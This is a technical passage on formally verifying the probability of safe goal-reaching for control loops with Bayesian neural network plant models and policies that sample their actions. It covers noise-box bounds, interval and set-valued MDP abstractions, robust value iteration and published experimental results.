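Here $p(w \mid \mathcal D)$ is the posterior density of the weights given the training data $\mathcal D$. The set $H_i$ contains the weight vectors that send every state in $q$, under every noise vector in the noise box, to cells with next-step values between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$, so the integral is the probability of drawing such weights. The probability that one noise component lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is $\eta$, so $\eta^n$ is the probability that all $n$ do. From the cells the state then reaches, the chance of success is at least $t_{i-1}$.

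The proof is a chain of inequalities. If $V$ is the true probability of success from the next state, then for every $x$ in $q$

$$\int \mathbb E\big[V(F_w(x)+v)\big]\,p(dw) \;\ge\; \eta^n \int \inf_{\gamma} V(F_w(x)+\gamma)\,p(dw) \;\ge\; \eta^n \sum_i t_{i-1}\Pr[w \in H_i].$$

The infimum is over the noise box. The left-hand inequality follows by the same step as for an enclosing set of actions. The right-hand inequality follows from discarding weights that belong to none of the sets and using the lower threshold for the rest.

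This argument requires the noise to be independent of the weights so that $\eta^n$ can come out of the integral. Without that independence, the verifier has to subtract $1-\eta^n$ instead, as in the informed worst case. The exponent $n$ requires the noise components to be independent of one another. Independence between steps also matters, because $L_{k+1}$ must remain a valid bound whatever weights and noise came before.

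The weights need not be independent. If they are independent and the posterior is Gaussian, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. For other posteriors, Wicker and colleagues suggest numerical or Monte Carlo integration. With Monte Carlo, the verifier has to include the sampling error in the bound.

### Why the noise goes into a box

The method averages over weights by splitting them into boxes, taking the worst case within each and multiplying it by the box's probability. It uses only one box for the noise, so step 5 only has to check whether a box of states lies entirely in good cells. The method also extends to non-additive noise if the verifier can find a noise box with known probability and propagate it through the plant.

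We can average over additive Gaussian noise instead, which gives a much tighter bound. In the Gaussian example at $x=2$ without action noise, $x' = 1 + 0.2z_1 + 0.4z_3$, where $z_1$ comes from the weight and $z_3$ from the plant. The true probability that $x'$ stays between $-2$ and 2 is 0.987.

With $\eta = 0.99$, the noise box extends 1.03 either side of zero, so only weights with $z_1 \le -0.15$ keep the state in range under every noise value in the box. These weights have probability 0.44, and the bound is 0.435. The best symmetric noise box has $\eta = 0.907$ and gives a bound of 0.861. If we instead split $z_1$ into six intervals of length 1 between $-3$ and 3, and compute the Gaussian probability of staying in range for the worst weight in each, the bound is 0.975.

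The drawback is more bookkeeping, because for each weight box the verifier would need a lower bound on the probability of landing in each group of good cells, for every possible centre of the noise.

### A ceiling on the certified probability

The factor $\eta^n$ applies at every step before the run reaches the goal. A non-goal cell can therefore have a bound of at most $\eta^n$, a cell from which no weight box reaches the goal in fewer than two steps can have at most $\eta^{2n}$, and so on. If a state needs at least $m$ steps, then

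$$L_0(q) \le \eta^{nm}.$$

As with boxed action noise, this limit holds no matter how good the controller is. Wicker and colleagues used $\eta = 0.99$ in both papers. The table gives the limit for a four-dimensional state.

| Steps needed | $\eta = 0.99$ | $\eta = 0.999$ | $\eta = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.996 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.669 | 0.961 | 0.996 |
| 30 | 0.299 | 0.887 | 0.988 |
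| 50 | 0.134 | 0.819 | 0.980 |

Raising $\eta$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the noise box only about 1.5 times as wide, extending it from 2.58 to 3.89 standard deviations on either side. The wider box weakens the bound more near an obstacle, so a smaller $\eta$ may work better there. Because the proof treats one step at a time, the verifier can choose a different $\eta$ for each cell and step.

Some published figures are hard to reconcile with this ceiling. In the 2021 experiments with a 30-step horizon, Wicker and colleagues describe bounds close to 1 for a four-dimensional object roughly ten steps from its goal, where the ceiling is 0.67. They also report an average bound of 0.9706 for a hovercraft, which is above even the one-step ceiling. That ceiling is 0.961 for the four state variables in the hovercraft's equations and 0.951 for the five listed in the table of settings.

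The same question arises for the 2023 results. In one layout, the average bound over all cells is 0.789, and 80.8% of cells have a non-zero bound, so the average over certified cells is 0.976. Goal cells have the value 1 and can raise the average above 0.961, but they would have to make up at least 40% of the certified cells to raise it to 0.976. The experiments may instead have applied the noise factor differently from the theorem. Wicker and colleagues do not discuss the ceiling, and anyone relying on these figures would need to check the published code.

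### What the experiments found

The 2021 experiments compare certified bounds with success rates in 100 simulated runs from starting states close to the goal. The simulations use the learned Bayesian model, so the comparison measures how loose the bounds are, not how accurate the model is.

| Task | Learned policy: simulated | Learned policy: certified | Synthesised policy: simulated | Synthesised policy: certified |
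|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck, open space | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car, zigzag of obstacles | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, open space | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Wicker and colleagues synthesised policies by choosing actions to raise the certified bound. In an obstacle task, states directly behind the obstacle had a certified bound of 0, although simulated runs from those states reached the goal safely.

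The 2023 experiments used a puck with two position and two velocity coordinates. The controller pushed it with a force in each direction, and it had to reach a goal in three layouts. V1 has one obstacle between the start and the goal, V2 adds two more that block off one side, and Zigzag has five interleaving triangles. The plant model was a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units.

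Wicker and colleagues trained most of these models with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which produces a list of sampled weight vectors. For V1 they also tried variational inference (VI), which fits a Gaussian distribution to the posterior. To synthesise a policy, they tested 100 possible forces in each cell and kept the one with the highest bound.

| Layout, training method and policy | Simulated success | Average certified bound | Share of cells with a non-zero bound |
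|---|---|---|---|
| V1, HMC, learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| V1, HMC, synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| V2, HMC, learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| V2, HMC, synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag, HMC, learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag, HMC, synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |
| V1, VI, learned | 0.832 | 0.399 | 0.696 |
| V1, VI, synthesised | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.851 |

The certified figures are averages over the whole state space, including cells with a bound of zero, so looseness in the bounds explains only part of the gap between these figures and simulated success. The learned policies were trained on a reward that penalises closeness to obstacles, and their training did not favour a high bound. A low bound for an ordinary learned policy may therefore reflect how hard the policy is to verify as much as how safe it is.

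Both papers print the synthesis formula with the upper threshold $t_i$ instead of the lower threshold $t_{i-1}$. This is probably a misprint, because $t_i$ would not give a lower bound, so implementations should use $t_{i-1}$.

Certifying a policy over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 logical processor cores, and synthesis took eight. The grid listed for V1 has 35 × 35 × 5 × 5, or 30,625, cells. If the certification used that grid, it made about 1.5 million cell evaluations, at roughly 1.3 core-seconds each. Halving the cell width in all four dimensions would multiply the work by 16, so certification would take about four days.

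The bound also gets looser as the network gets deeper. With 12 units per layer, the average was 0.811 for one hidden layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer average to 0.867 and increased the run time by half. Much of the loss therefore came from covering too little of the posterior.

A full grid is infeasible in higher dimensions. Wicker and colleagues instead checked a single step towards a nearby goal and obtained a bound of about 0.5 in 48 dimensions. If all 48 are state dimensions, the noise factor alone caps this bound at $0.99^{48} \approx 0.62$.

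### What the guarantee refers to

The certificate holds only relative to the posterior, so a certified 0.789 bounds the real puck's probability of success only if the posterior describes the real plant well. An overconfident model makes a policy easier to certify without making it safer. On V1, VI gave the learned policy an average bound 1.88 times as high as HMC did, which Wicker and colleagues attribute to VI's tendency to underestimate uncertainty.

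HMC approximates the posterior with a finite list of networks, 500 for V1 and V2 and 250 for Zigzag. The algorithm can check each network separately instead of using weight boxes, and the integral becomes the fraction of networks that pass. The certificate is exact for this list but does not account for the difference between the list and the true posterior.

Redrawing the model's weights at every step adds another gap between the model and the real plant, whose dynamics do not change at random. Suppose the posterior over a vehicle's constant drift has a standard deviation of 0.01 per step. If the drift is redrawn at every step, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the position after 50 steps is about 0.07. With the same drift throughout, the standard deviation is 0.5. The certificate can therefore be too optimistic even if the posterior is exact.

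Both problems largely disappear when the uncertain weights are in the controller. The engineer chooses the distribution the controller samples from, so there is no unknown true distribution to match. The controller can also actually redraw its weights at each step. The guarantee then depends on the plant equation and the plant noise distribution.

### Adding sampled actions

The method needs a new derivation for policies that sample their actions, and none of these experiments tested that extension. A Gaussian policy's action is $u = m(x) + s(x)e$, where the network computes $m$ and $s$, and $e$ is a vector of $c$ independent standard Gaussian variables.

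One option is a third integral. The vector $e$ is independent of the state, the weights and the plant noise, so the algorithm can treat it as $c$ additional random weights. It draws $w$ and $e$ together, places a box around the pair, and propagates the cell, both boxes and the noise box through the loop. If the kept boxes are $\hat H_j \times \hat E_j$ and do not overlap, the total probability is

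$$R = \eta^n \sum_j \Pr[w \in \hat H_j]\,\Pr[e \in \hat E_j].$$

The ceiling stays at $\eta^{nm}$. If $w$ belongs to the controller, this bound covers random weights, sampled actions and plant noise together.

The other option is a second noise box, which contains each component of $e$ with probability $\eta_a$. The verifier then keeps only weights that work for every action noise in the box, and

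$$R = \eta^n\,\eta_a^{\,c} \int_{H} p(w \mid \mathcal D)\,dw.$$

This avoids sampling $e$ but lowers the ceiling to $(\eta^n\eta_a^c)^m$. With four state dimensions, two action dimensions, ten steps and both probabilities at 0.99, the ceiling falls from 0.67 to 0.55.

The Gaussian example shows a larger difference. At $x=2$ with action noise, the true probability of staying between $-2$ and 2 is 0.968. The table assumes that the verifier finds the good weights exactly.

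| Treatment of the action noise | Both $\eta$ and $\eta_a$ at 0.99 | Best symmetric boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged (third integral) | 0.462 | 0.751 |
| Boxed (second box) | 0.00003 | 0.473 |

The third integral is clearly better here, and it should add little computation because action noise usually has far fewer dimensions than the weights. For a policy with finitely many actions, the uniform number $r$ can replace $e$. A box of $r$ values in which the policy switches between two actions passes only if both actions lead to good cells. Such boxes are unavoidable when the action probabilities vary across a cell, so the cells have to be small.

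### Tighter bounds for Bayesian networks

The weight boxes are the weakest part of the method for larger networks. The puck's model has six inputs, 50 hidden units and four outputs, which gives 554 weights and biases. If these are independent Gaussians, a box extending three standard deviations either side of every mean has probability 0.22. At two standard deviations the probability is about $10^{-11}$, so no practical number of such boxes would cover a useful share of the posterior. A box extending four standard deviations contains most of the posterior, but interval propagation through it is likely to give loose bounds.

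Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, address this by growing the boxes, which had a fixed size in earlier work. Their first algorithm expands each safe box in equal steps until the check fails. The second uses the network's gradient to expand further in directions that do not risk violating the property.

They illustrate this with a two-weight network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is safe if its output is at most 1. With standard Gaussian weights, the true probability of safe weights is about 0.95. A box from $-1$ to 1 in each weight is safe and has probability 0.47. Extending the box to $-4$ on the negative side keeps it safe and raises the probability to 0.71.

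Batten and colleagues report bounds for image classifiers that are up to 40% tighter than the earlier method's. They consider a single prediction, but their boxes could replace the fixed ones in step 3, since the recursion works with any set of verified weights. An improvement at each step would also compound over a run.

A better propagation method would give tighter bounds from the same boxes. CROWN bounds a network's output with linear functions of its input instead of constants, which preserves some of the dependence that intervals lose. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends CROWN to networks whose weights lie in intervals. This is difficult because a weight's sign normally determines which linear bound to use, and the sign is unknown when the interval contains zero. The paper concerns training guarantees, such as resistance to tampered data, but its bounds could in principle replace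 interval propagation in step 4.

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) avoids weight boxes by treating the network's layers as time steps. If the input to a layer is fixed and its weights are Gaussian, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are also Gaussian, with a known mean and variance. If weights in different layers are independent, the expected output can therefore be computed by a backward recursion that averages over one layer's weights at a time. The functions in this recursion have no simple form, so the method bounds them above and below with piecewise linear functions.

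These bounds can be much tighter than those from a competing method that cuts off the weight distribution. For a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on robot-arm data, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the expected output was 0.040, against 24.7 for the competing method with weights cut off at three standard deviations. Depth remains a problem, because with three such layers the gap was 69, too wide to be useful for control, although the competing method's gap was in the millions.

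Adams and colleagues bound an expected output, but reach-avoid requires the expected probability of success from the next state. Their recursion also works for other functions of the output, provided the verifier can bound them with linear pieces. Their method might therefore work inside the recursion over time, with the next-step values $L_{k+1}$, averaged over the plant noise, as the function. However, their calculations took 13 seconds on average for one input region of the robot-arm data, so 1.5 million cell evaluations would take about 230 days on the same machine. If the policy does not change over time, the verifier could reuse much of the work between steps.

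*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) approximates the output distribution of a network with random weights by a mixture of Gaussians and bounds the error in Wasserstein distance. This bound does not by itself limit the error in the probability of a set, because a small shift can move a lot of probability across the set's boundary. Averaging over Gaussian plant noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ solves this problem, because the success probability then changes by at most $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance. An approximation within $\delta$ therefore changes the one-step result by at most $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$. The approximation covers only finitely many inputs, but a reach-avoid proof would also have to cover the states between them.

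These techniques all concern single predictions or training. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 papers that build them into a reach-avoid recursion, though some may exist.

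## Interval abstractions for policies that sample their actions

The backward recursion for Bayesian networks loosens its bound at every step by a factor that accounts for the chance that the plant noise leaves its box. An interval abstraction has no such factor, because it replaces the continuous loop with a finite model whose transition probabilities lie in known intervals and takes the worst case over those intervals. Bacci and Parker use this approach for neural network policies that sample their actions, but their plant is deterministic. With a disturbed plant, the verifier has to combine intervals for the policy with intervals for the plant, and combining them carelessly loosens the bound.

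### From a continuous loop to an interval MDP

The construction has three steps.

1. Divide the safe region into cells, so that each cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside the goal. Treat everything beyond the safe region as one unsafe state.
2. For each cell $q$ and each possible next cell $q'$, find a lower and an upper bound on the probability $K(q' \mid x)$ that hold for every state $x$ in $q$.
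3. Treat the cells as the states of a finite model. At each step an adversary chooses the next-cell probabilities, which must lie in their intervals and add up to one.

The abstraction is an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), which gives each transition between cells a range of probabilities. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, contrasts it with abstractions that give each transition a single probability. Two states in the same cell usually have different probabilities of reaching the next cell, so a single number rarely fits the whole cell. In an interval MDP, an adversary chooses the probabilities from within the ranges. The real probabilities are always among its options, so its worst case is a valid lower bound on the probability of success.

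Suppose the roadside cell contains many waiting positions, and the probability that the vehicle goes fast varies between 0.1 and 0.3 across them. The road is still icy with probability 0.1. The vehicle then crosses with probability between 0.54 and 0.62, crashes with probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and waits with probability between 0.35 and 0.45.

### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration is the backward recursion with an adversary in it. Let $\mathcal P(q)$ be the set of next-cell distributions that the intervals allow. The values in the goal, in the unsafe state and at the final step are the same as before. At earlier steps, every other cell has the value

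$$L_k(q) = \min_{\mu \in \mathcal P(q)} \sum_{q'} \mu(q')\,L_{k+1}(q').$$

Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, describe the standard way to find this minimum, which first gives every next cell its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability to cells in increasing order of value, filling each to its upper bound before moving to the next.

At the roadside, the lower bounds add up to $0.54 + 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.90$, which leaves a probability of 0.10 to assign. The worst case adds 0.02 to the crash state, bringing it to its upper bound of 0.03, and the other 0.08 to waiting, bringing it to 0.43. The guaranteed value is therefore $0.54 + 0.43L$, where $L$ is the value with one step fewer. This gives 0.540, 0.772 and 0.872 for one, two and three steps.

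The true three-step probability is at least 0.892 if the probability of going fast is fixed at any value in the range. The bound is lower because the adversary combined a crash probability of 0.03 with a crossing probability of 0.54. No state in the cell has both, because the first requires going fast with probability 0.3 and the second requires going fast with probability 0.1.

Without a time limit, the recursion runs until the values converge. Badings and colleagues start it from zero outside the goal, so the values approach their limit from below and stopping early still gives a valid lower bound.

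### Bounding the probability of each action

Bacci and Parker's policies have a finite set of actions. The network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

The interval abstraction requires a lower and an upper bound on every $p_j$ in each cell. These bounds come from mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. One zero-or-one variable per ReLU unit records whether the unit outputs zero, so the whole network can be written as linear constraints.

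Softmax isn't linear, so Bacci and Parker maximise and minimise each logit instead of each action's probability. This takes $2m$ optimisations for $m$ actions. The upper bound on the probability $p_j$ comes from the highest value of $z_j$ and the lowest values of the other logits. Their printed formula uses one minus each of those lowest values, which is probably a misprint. If two logits both range from 0 to 1, the correct upper bound is $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$, but the printed formula gives 0.5, which the policy can exceed.

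Bounding the logits separately can give loose probability bounds even with the right formula. If the two logits are always equal, both probabilities stay at 0.5, but the computed interval is 0.27 to 0.73. Since $p_j = 1/(1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{z_i - z_j})$, a verifier could instead bound the differences between logits, which are also linear in the network's outputs. This takes $m(m-1)$ optimisations, which for policies with two or three actions is no more than the $2m$ needed to bound the logits separately.

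The method splits a cell if the interval for some action is wider than a threshold $\varphi$. It first samples 1,000 states from the cell and evaluates the network there. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than $\varphi$, it splits the cell without solving any optimisation problem. Otherwise it computes the exact logit ranges to check the interval's width. It looks for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely, and it sets a minimum thickness for the pieces.

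Bacci and Parker build cells starting from the initial states instead of using a fixed grid. For each piece of a cell and each action, they compute a region that contains every possible next state, and these regions become the next cells. This works because a deterministic plant gives one region per action.

### Why the abstract maximum is a valid bound

The property is the probability of entering a failure state within $k$ steps, so the analysis maximizes this probability over both the choice of probabilities and the choice of piece within a cell. By the theorem, for any state $s$ in a cell $\hat s$, the true failure probability $V_k(s)$ is at most the abstract maximum $U_k(\hat s)$.

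The proof is by induction. Let $E(s,a)$ be the next state after action $a$, and $\hat E(\hat s_j,a)$ the region that contains it, where $\hat s_j$ is the piece of the cell that contains $s$. Then

$$V_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V_{k-1}(E(s,a)) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,U_{k-1}(\hat E(\hat s_j,a)) \;\le\; U_k(\hat s).$$

The left-hand inequality is the induction hypothesis. The right-hand inequality holds because the true action probabilities lie in their intervals and sum to one, so the set over which $U_k$ maximizes includes them.

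Bacci and Parker's proof sets every transition to the upper end of its interval. Those upper ends usually add up to more than one, so they don't form a probability distribution, and the proof as printed establishes only a looser bound. The theorem is still correct, as the inequalities above show.

A lower bound on the reach-avoid probability needs the opposite approach. The verifier takes the minimum over both the pieces and the probabilities, and counts a region as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal. Controller-design software normally takes the maximum over the available choices. If those choices are pieces of a cell, this amounts to assuming that the vehicle is always in the most favourable piece, so the result is not a guaranteed lower bound.

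### What the experiments found

Bacci and Parker tested three tasks on a four-core computer with a three-hour limit per run. The horizons are short because they are roughly the longest the method could handle in that time. Building the abstraction took most of the time.

In the bouncing ball task, a paddle must keep a ball from coming to rest for 20 steps. With rectangular cells, the bound on the failure probability was 0.63. With octagonal cells it was 0.0, which proves the policy safe over that horizon. Runtime rose only from 30 to 33 minutes. For a smaller set of starting states, both shapes gave a bound of 0.0 in one or two minutes.

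These runs used an optional shortcut that merges a new region into an earlier one that contains it, which makes the model smaller but less precise. Without merging, rectangles gave 0.006 for the larger starting set after 91 minutes.

In the cruise control task, a car chooses between accelerating and braking, and must avoid hitting the car ahead for seven steps. The table gives the bound on the collision probability and the time in minutes. The directional polyhedra have faces chosen to follow the policy's decision boundaries.

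| Cell shape | $\varphi = 0.33$, merged | $\varphi = 0.33$, not merged | $\varphi = 0.5$, merged | $\varphi = 0.5$, not merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.084 (85) | 0.040 (176) | 0.62 (29) | 0.17 (64) |
| Octagons | 0.078 (60) | 0.031 (152) | 0.12 (30) | 0.12 (52) |
| Directional polyhedra | 0.47 (70) | 0.038 (113) | 0.53 (34) | 0.16 (48) |

Each figure in the table is a valid upper bound on the collision probability of the same policy, so the true probability is at most 0.031. The bounds range from 0.031 to 0.62 because they come from different abstractions. Bacci and Parker do not compare them with simulated failure rates, so it is unclear how far 0.031 is above the true probability.

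For the third task, balancing a pendulum with three actions, the bound over six steps was 0.057 and took about 70 minutes to compute. Merging reduced the number of regions from 5,436 to 1,494 without changing the bound. Runs with smaller values of $\varphi$ or other cell shapes timed out.

### Deterministic policies whose actions can fail

Intervals are necessary here because the policy's action probabilities vary from state to state. The earlier method in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) needed only ordinary probabilities because the policy was deterministic and the randomness came from faults in executing its actions. An action could fail to execute, or it could "stick" and execute twice. In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of sticking.

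That method splits each cell until the policy takes the same action throughout each piece. The possible outcomes then have the same probabilities for every state in the piece, such as 0.8 for one execution and 0.2 for two, so the abstraction is an ordinary MDP. A policy that samples its actions seldom has constant action probabilities over any piece, so splitting cannot remove the intervals completely.

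The 2020 method also reached seven steps on both of its tasks. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 states, and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. The model of a pole balanced on a cart had up to about 75,000. The runs took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the pole.

Combining the two methods is straightforward because the faults have known probabilities. If the policy brakes with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and braking sticks with probability 0.2, the vehicle brakes twice with probability between 0.08 and 0.12. Gaussian noise is harder to handle because the plant's probabilities then also vary across a cell.

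### Multiplying policy intervals by plant intervals

With continuous plant noise, a fixed set of cells is more practical than regions computed step by step. Suppose that for every state in cell $q$ the policy takes action $a$ with probability between $\pi_L(a)$ and $\pi_U(a)$, and that this action leads to cell $q'$ with probability between $T_L(q' \mid a)$ and $T_U(q' \mid a)$. The combined kernel is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so

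$$\sum_a \pi_L(a)\,T_L(q' \mid a) \;\le\; K(q' \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi_U(a)\,T_U(q' \mid a).$$

Combining the intervals requires the next state to depend on the controller's random draws only through the action. If it does, a verifier can use the combined intervals directly in an interval MDP and run robust value iteration. The bound covers sampled actions and plant noise together, but it is looser than necessary.

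Suppose a policy takes each of two actions with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The first action leads to failure with probability at most 0.1, and the second with probability at most 0.3. Multiplying the upper ends gives $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, but the action probabilities must sum to one, so they cannot both be 0.6. The worst case gives the first action probability 0.4 and the second 0.6, for a failure probability of $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.22$.

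Requiring the next-cell probabilities to add up to one does not remove this slack. The product formula gives a lower bound of $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.64$ on the probability that the vehicle avoids failure, which allows a failure probability of 0.24. The slack can grow with the number of actions. With ten actions, each taken with probability between 0.05 and 0.15 and each failing with probability up to 0.1, the product formula gives an upper bound of 0.15 on the failure probability, although the true probability cannot exceed 0.1.

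### Optimising in two stages

To remove this slack, keep the two sets of intervals separate and let the adversary choose in two stages. For a lower bound on success, the verifier first finds the worst value of each action,

$$h_a = \min_{\mu_a} \sum_{q'} \mu_a(q')\,L_{k+1}(q'),$$

where $\mu_a$ ranges over the next-cell distributions that the plant intervals allow for action $a$. It then finds the worst action probabilities:

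$$L_k(q) = \min_{p} \sum_a p_a h_a, \qquad \pi_L(a) \le p_a \le \pi_U(a), \quad \sum_a p_a = 1.$$

Optimising the two stages separately gives the same bound as optimising them jointly, because the weights $p_a$ cannot be negative and so the worst $\mu_a$ for each action does not depend on them. The greedy procedure solves both stages. Existing software for interval MDPs can do the calculation if the verifier adds an intermediate state for every pair of cell and action. The policy's intervals then label the transitions into the intermediate states, the plant's intervals label the transitions out of them, and the horizon doubles.

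The table applies the methods to the roadside cell, where the vehicle goes fast with probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Method | Within three steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Products of interval ends | 0.859 | 0.945 |
| Exact range for each next state | 0.872 | 0.947 |
| Two stages | 0.892 | 0.954 |

The product formula gives a range of 0.44 to 0.72 for the probability of crossing in one step, but the exact range is 0.54 to 0.62. The two-stage values equal the true worst case over vehicles whose probability of going fast stays fixed for the whole run.

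### Slack that two stages leave

The two-stage calculation still bounds the policy and the plant separately, although both depend on the same state. Suppose a risky action becomes less likely across a cell, falling from probability 0.6 on the left to 0.4 on the right, while its failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If both change linearly and the other action never fails, the highest failure probability in the cell is $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, at the right-hand edge. The separate bounds give $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. Splitting the cell into halves reduces this to 0.15, and splitting it into quarters reduces it to 0.135.

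The bound also becomes looser because the adversary can choose afresh at every step. Badings and colleagues note that it may pick a different distribution each time a run visits the same cell. Suppose a vehicle drives through two gates with a constant sideways offset $c$ between 0 (left) and 1 (right). It hits the first gate with probability $0.2c$ and the second with probability $0.2(1-c)$. For any fixed offset, it passes both with probability at least 0.8. If each gate has one cell covering all offsets, the adversary can put the vehicle on the right at the first gate and on the left at the second, so the bound falls to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Smaller cells raise this bound if the transition bounds ensure that a vehicle on the left stays on the left.

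The same freedom makes the bound valid for any hidden quantity that keeps the probabilities within their intervals, whether that quantity stays constant or changes at every step.

### Sending probability to sets of cells

Using a separate probability interval for each next cell also discards information about the plant noise. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, show how this happens and propose a tighter model. They divide the possible noise values into regions with known probabilities. For each cell, action and noise region, they compute a reachable set that contains every possible next state. The lower bound for a next cell is the total probability of the noise regions whose reachable sets lie entirely inside that cell. The upper bound is the total probability of those whose reachable sets intersect it.

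In one of their examples, the noise has five regions with probability 0.2 each, and the six possible next cells lie in a row. Each reachable set overlaps two neighbouring cells, so every lower bound is zero. The upper bounds are 0.2 for the two end cells and 0.4 for the four between them. These bounds therefore allow an adversary to put all the probability on the first three cells. This is impossible in the real system, because one of the reachable sets lies entirely within the last two cells.

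Their set-valued MDP sends probability 0.2 to each pair of cells, and the adversary chooses only where within the pair the state lands. If $Q_c$ is the set of cells that the reachable set for noise region $c$ touches, the worst case for a given action is

$$\sum_c \Pr[v \in c]\;\min_{q' \in Q_c} L_{k+1}(q').$$

The verifier looks up the smallest value in each set, without solving a linear program. If success is impossible from the first three cells and certain from the others, the interval model gives a lower bound of 0 on the probability of success, and the set-valued model gives 0.4.

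Using finer cells does not improve the interval bound in this example. With 101 noise regions and 102 cells, and success impossible from the first 51, the interval bound is still 0, while the set-valued bound is 0.495. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) proves in general that set-valued abstractions converge to the best achievable probability as the cells and noise regions shrink. Interval MDPs built from reachable sets have no such guarantee. The proof assumes that the plant is known and responds smoothly enough to the state and the noise, and that the noise is bounded.

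Gracia and Lahijanian's 2025 experiments compare the models on the same cells and noise regions. In the two unicycle tasks, the aim is to find a controller that reaches a goal safely. In the room-heating task, it is to check a given controller for 15 steps. The table gives the average guaranteed probability over 100 random starting cells, followed by the success rate in simulation.

| Task | Cells | Noise regions | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
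|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, two dimensions | 901 | 145 | 0.645 (0.996) | 0.923 (0.999) |
| Unicycle, three dimensions | 27,001 | 37 | 0.048 (0.866) | 0.411 (0.913) |
| Unicycle, three dimensions | 27,001 | 101 | 0.479 (0.880) | 0.707 (0.909) |
| Heating in four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.857 (1.000) | 0.975 (1.000) |

The tighter, set-valued model was sometimes faster than the interval MDP. For the two-dimensional unicycle with 5,626 cells, computing the controller took 4.5 minutes with the set-valued model and 16.9 with the interval MDP. In the four-room task, the set-valued model took 6.8 minutes instead of 1.1 and needed 0.54 gigabytes instead of 0.20. An intermediate model, which puts intervals on overlapping groups of cells, requires solving a linear program at each update. It did not finish within six hours on the three-dimensional unicycle with 65 or more noise regions.

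These controllers are deterministic, but the model can treat a sampled action as part of the noise. In the two-action example, suppose the controller draws $r$ uniformly from $[0, 1]$. If $r$ is below 0.4, it takes the safer action everywhere in the cell, and if $r$ is above 0.6, it takes the riskier one. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the action depends on the exact state, so the adversary may choose the riskier one. The failure bound is $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.22$, the same as with two stages.

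The bound stays valid when the policy samples its action, because the soundness proof doesn't assume that the next state varies continuously with the noise. The 2026 convergence proof assumes this continuity, so it would need a new argument for a policy that jumps between actions as $r$ changes.

### Intervals from simulated transitions

All of these calculations need the plant's transition probabilities. When only a simulator is available, the verifier can estimate intervals for them from samples. Badings and colleagues' DARSY does this for plants whose dynamics and noise distribution are unknown. They list five earlier tools that all require an exact model: FAUST², StocHy, AMYTISS, SySCoRe and IMPaCT.

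DARSY simulates transitions from random states in each cell. It also needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart the next states from two different states can be under the same noise. Around each simulated next state, the tool draws a ball that contains the next state from every other point in the cell under the same noise. The number of balls inside a target cell gives a lower count, and the number that touch it gives an upper count. A standard confidence interval for proportions turns these counts into probability bounds. The tool divides the allowed error among all the intervals so that the final guarantee holds with the confidence the user sets.

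A cell that no sample reaches still gets a positive upper bound on its probability. With 1,000 samples and an error allowance of one in a million per interval, that bound is about 0.014, so 70 such cells would let the adversary send every run somewhere bad. DARSY uses one batch of samples to select a small group of plausible next cells and a second, independent batch to set their intervals. It treats all transitions outside the group as failures. It can also put intervals on blocks of cells, which limits how much probability the adversary can move into each block.

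For plants with linear nominal dynamics, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses those dynamics to decide which transitions are possible and uses data only to estimate the probabilities of disturbances. With enough samples, every transition probability is either exactly zero or lies in an interval that excludes zero.

DARSY designs deterministic controllers, but a user could in principle put an existing controller inside the simulator. Each simulated transition would then include a weight draw, an action draw and a plant disturbance, and the intervals would cover all three. A policy that switches between two actions at a threshold violates the Lipschitz condition this approach needs, because two nearby states can lead to different actions under the same random number. For such a policy, the verifier could sample the plant separately for each action,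 then combine the results with policy intervals.

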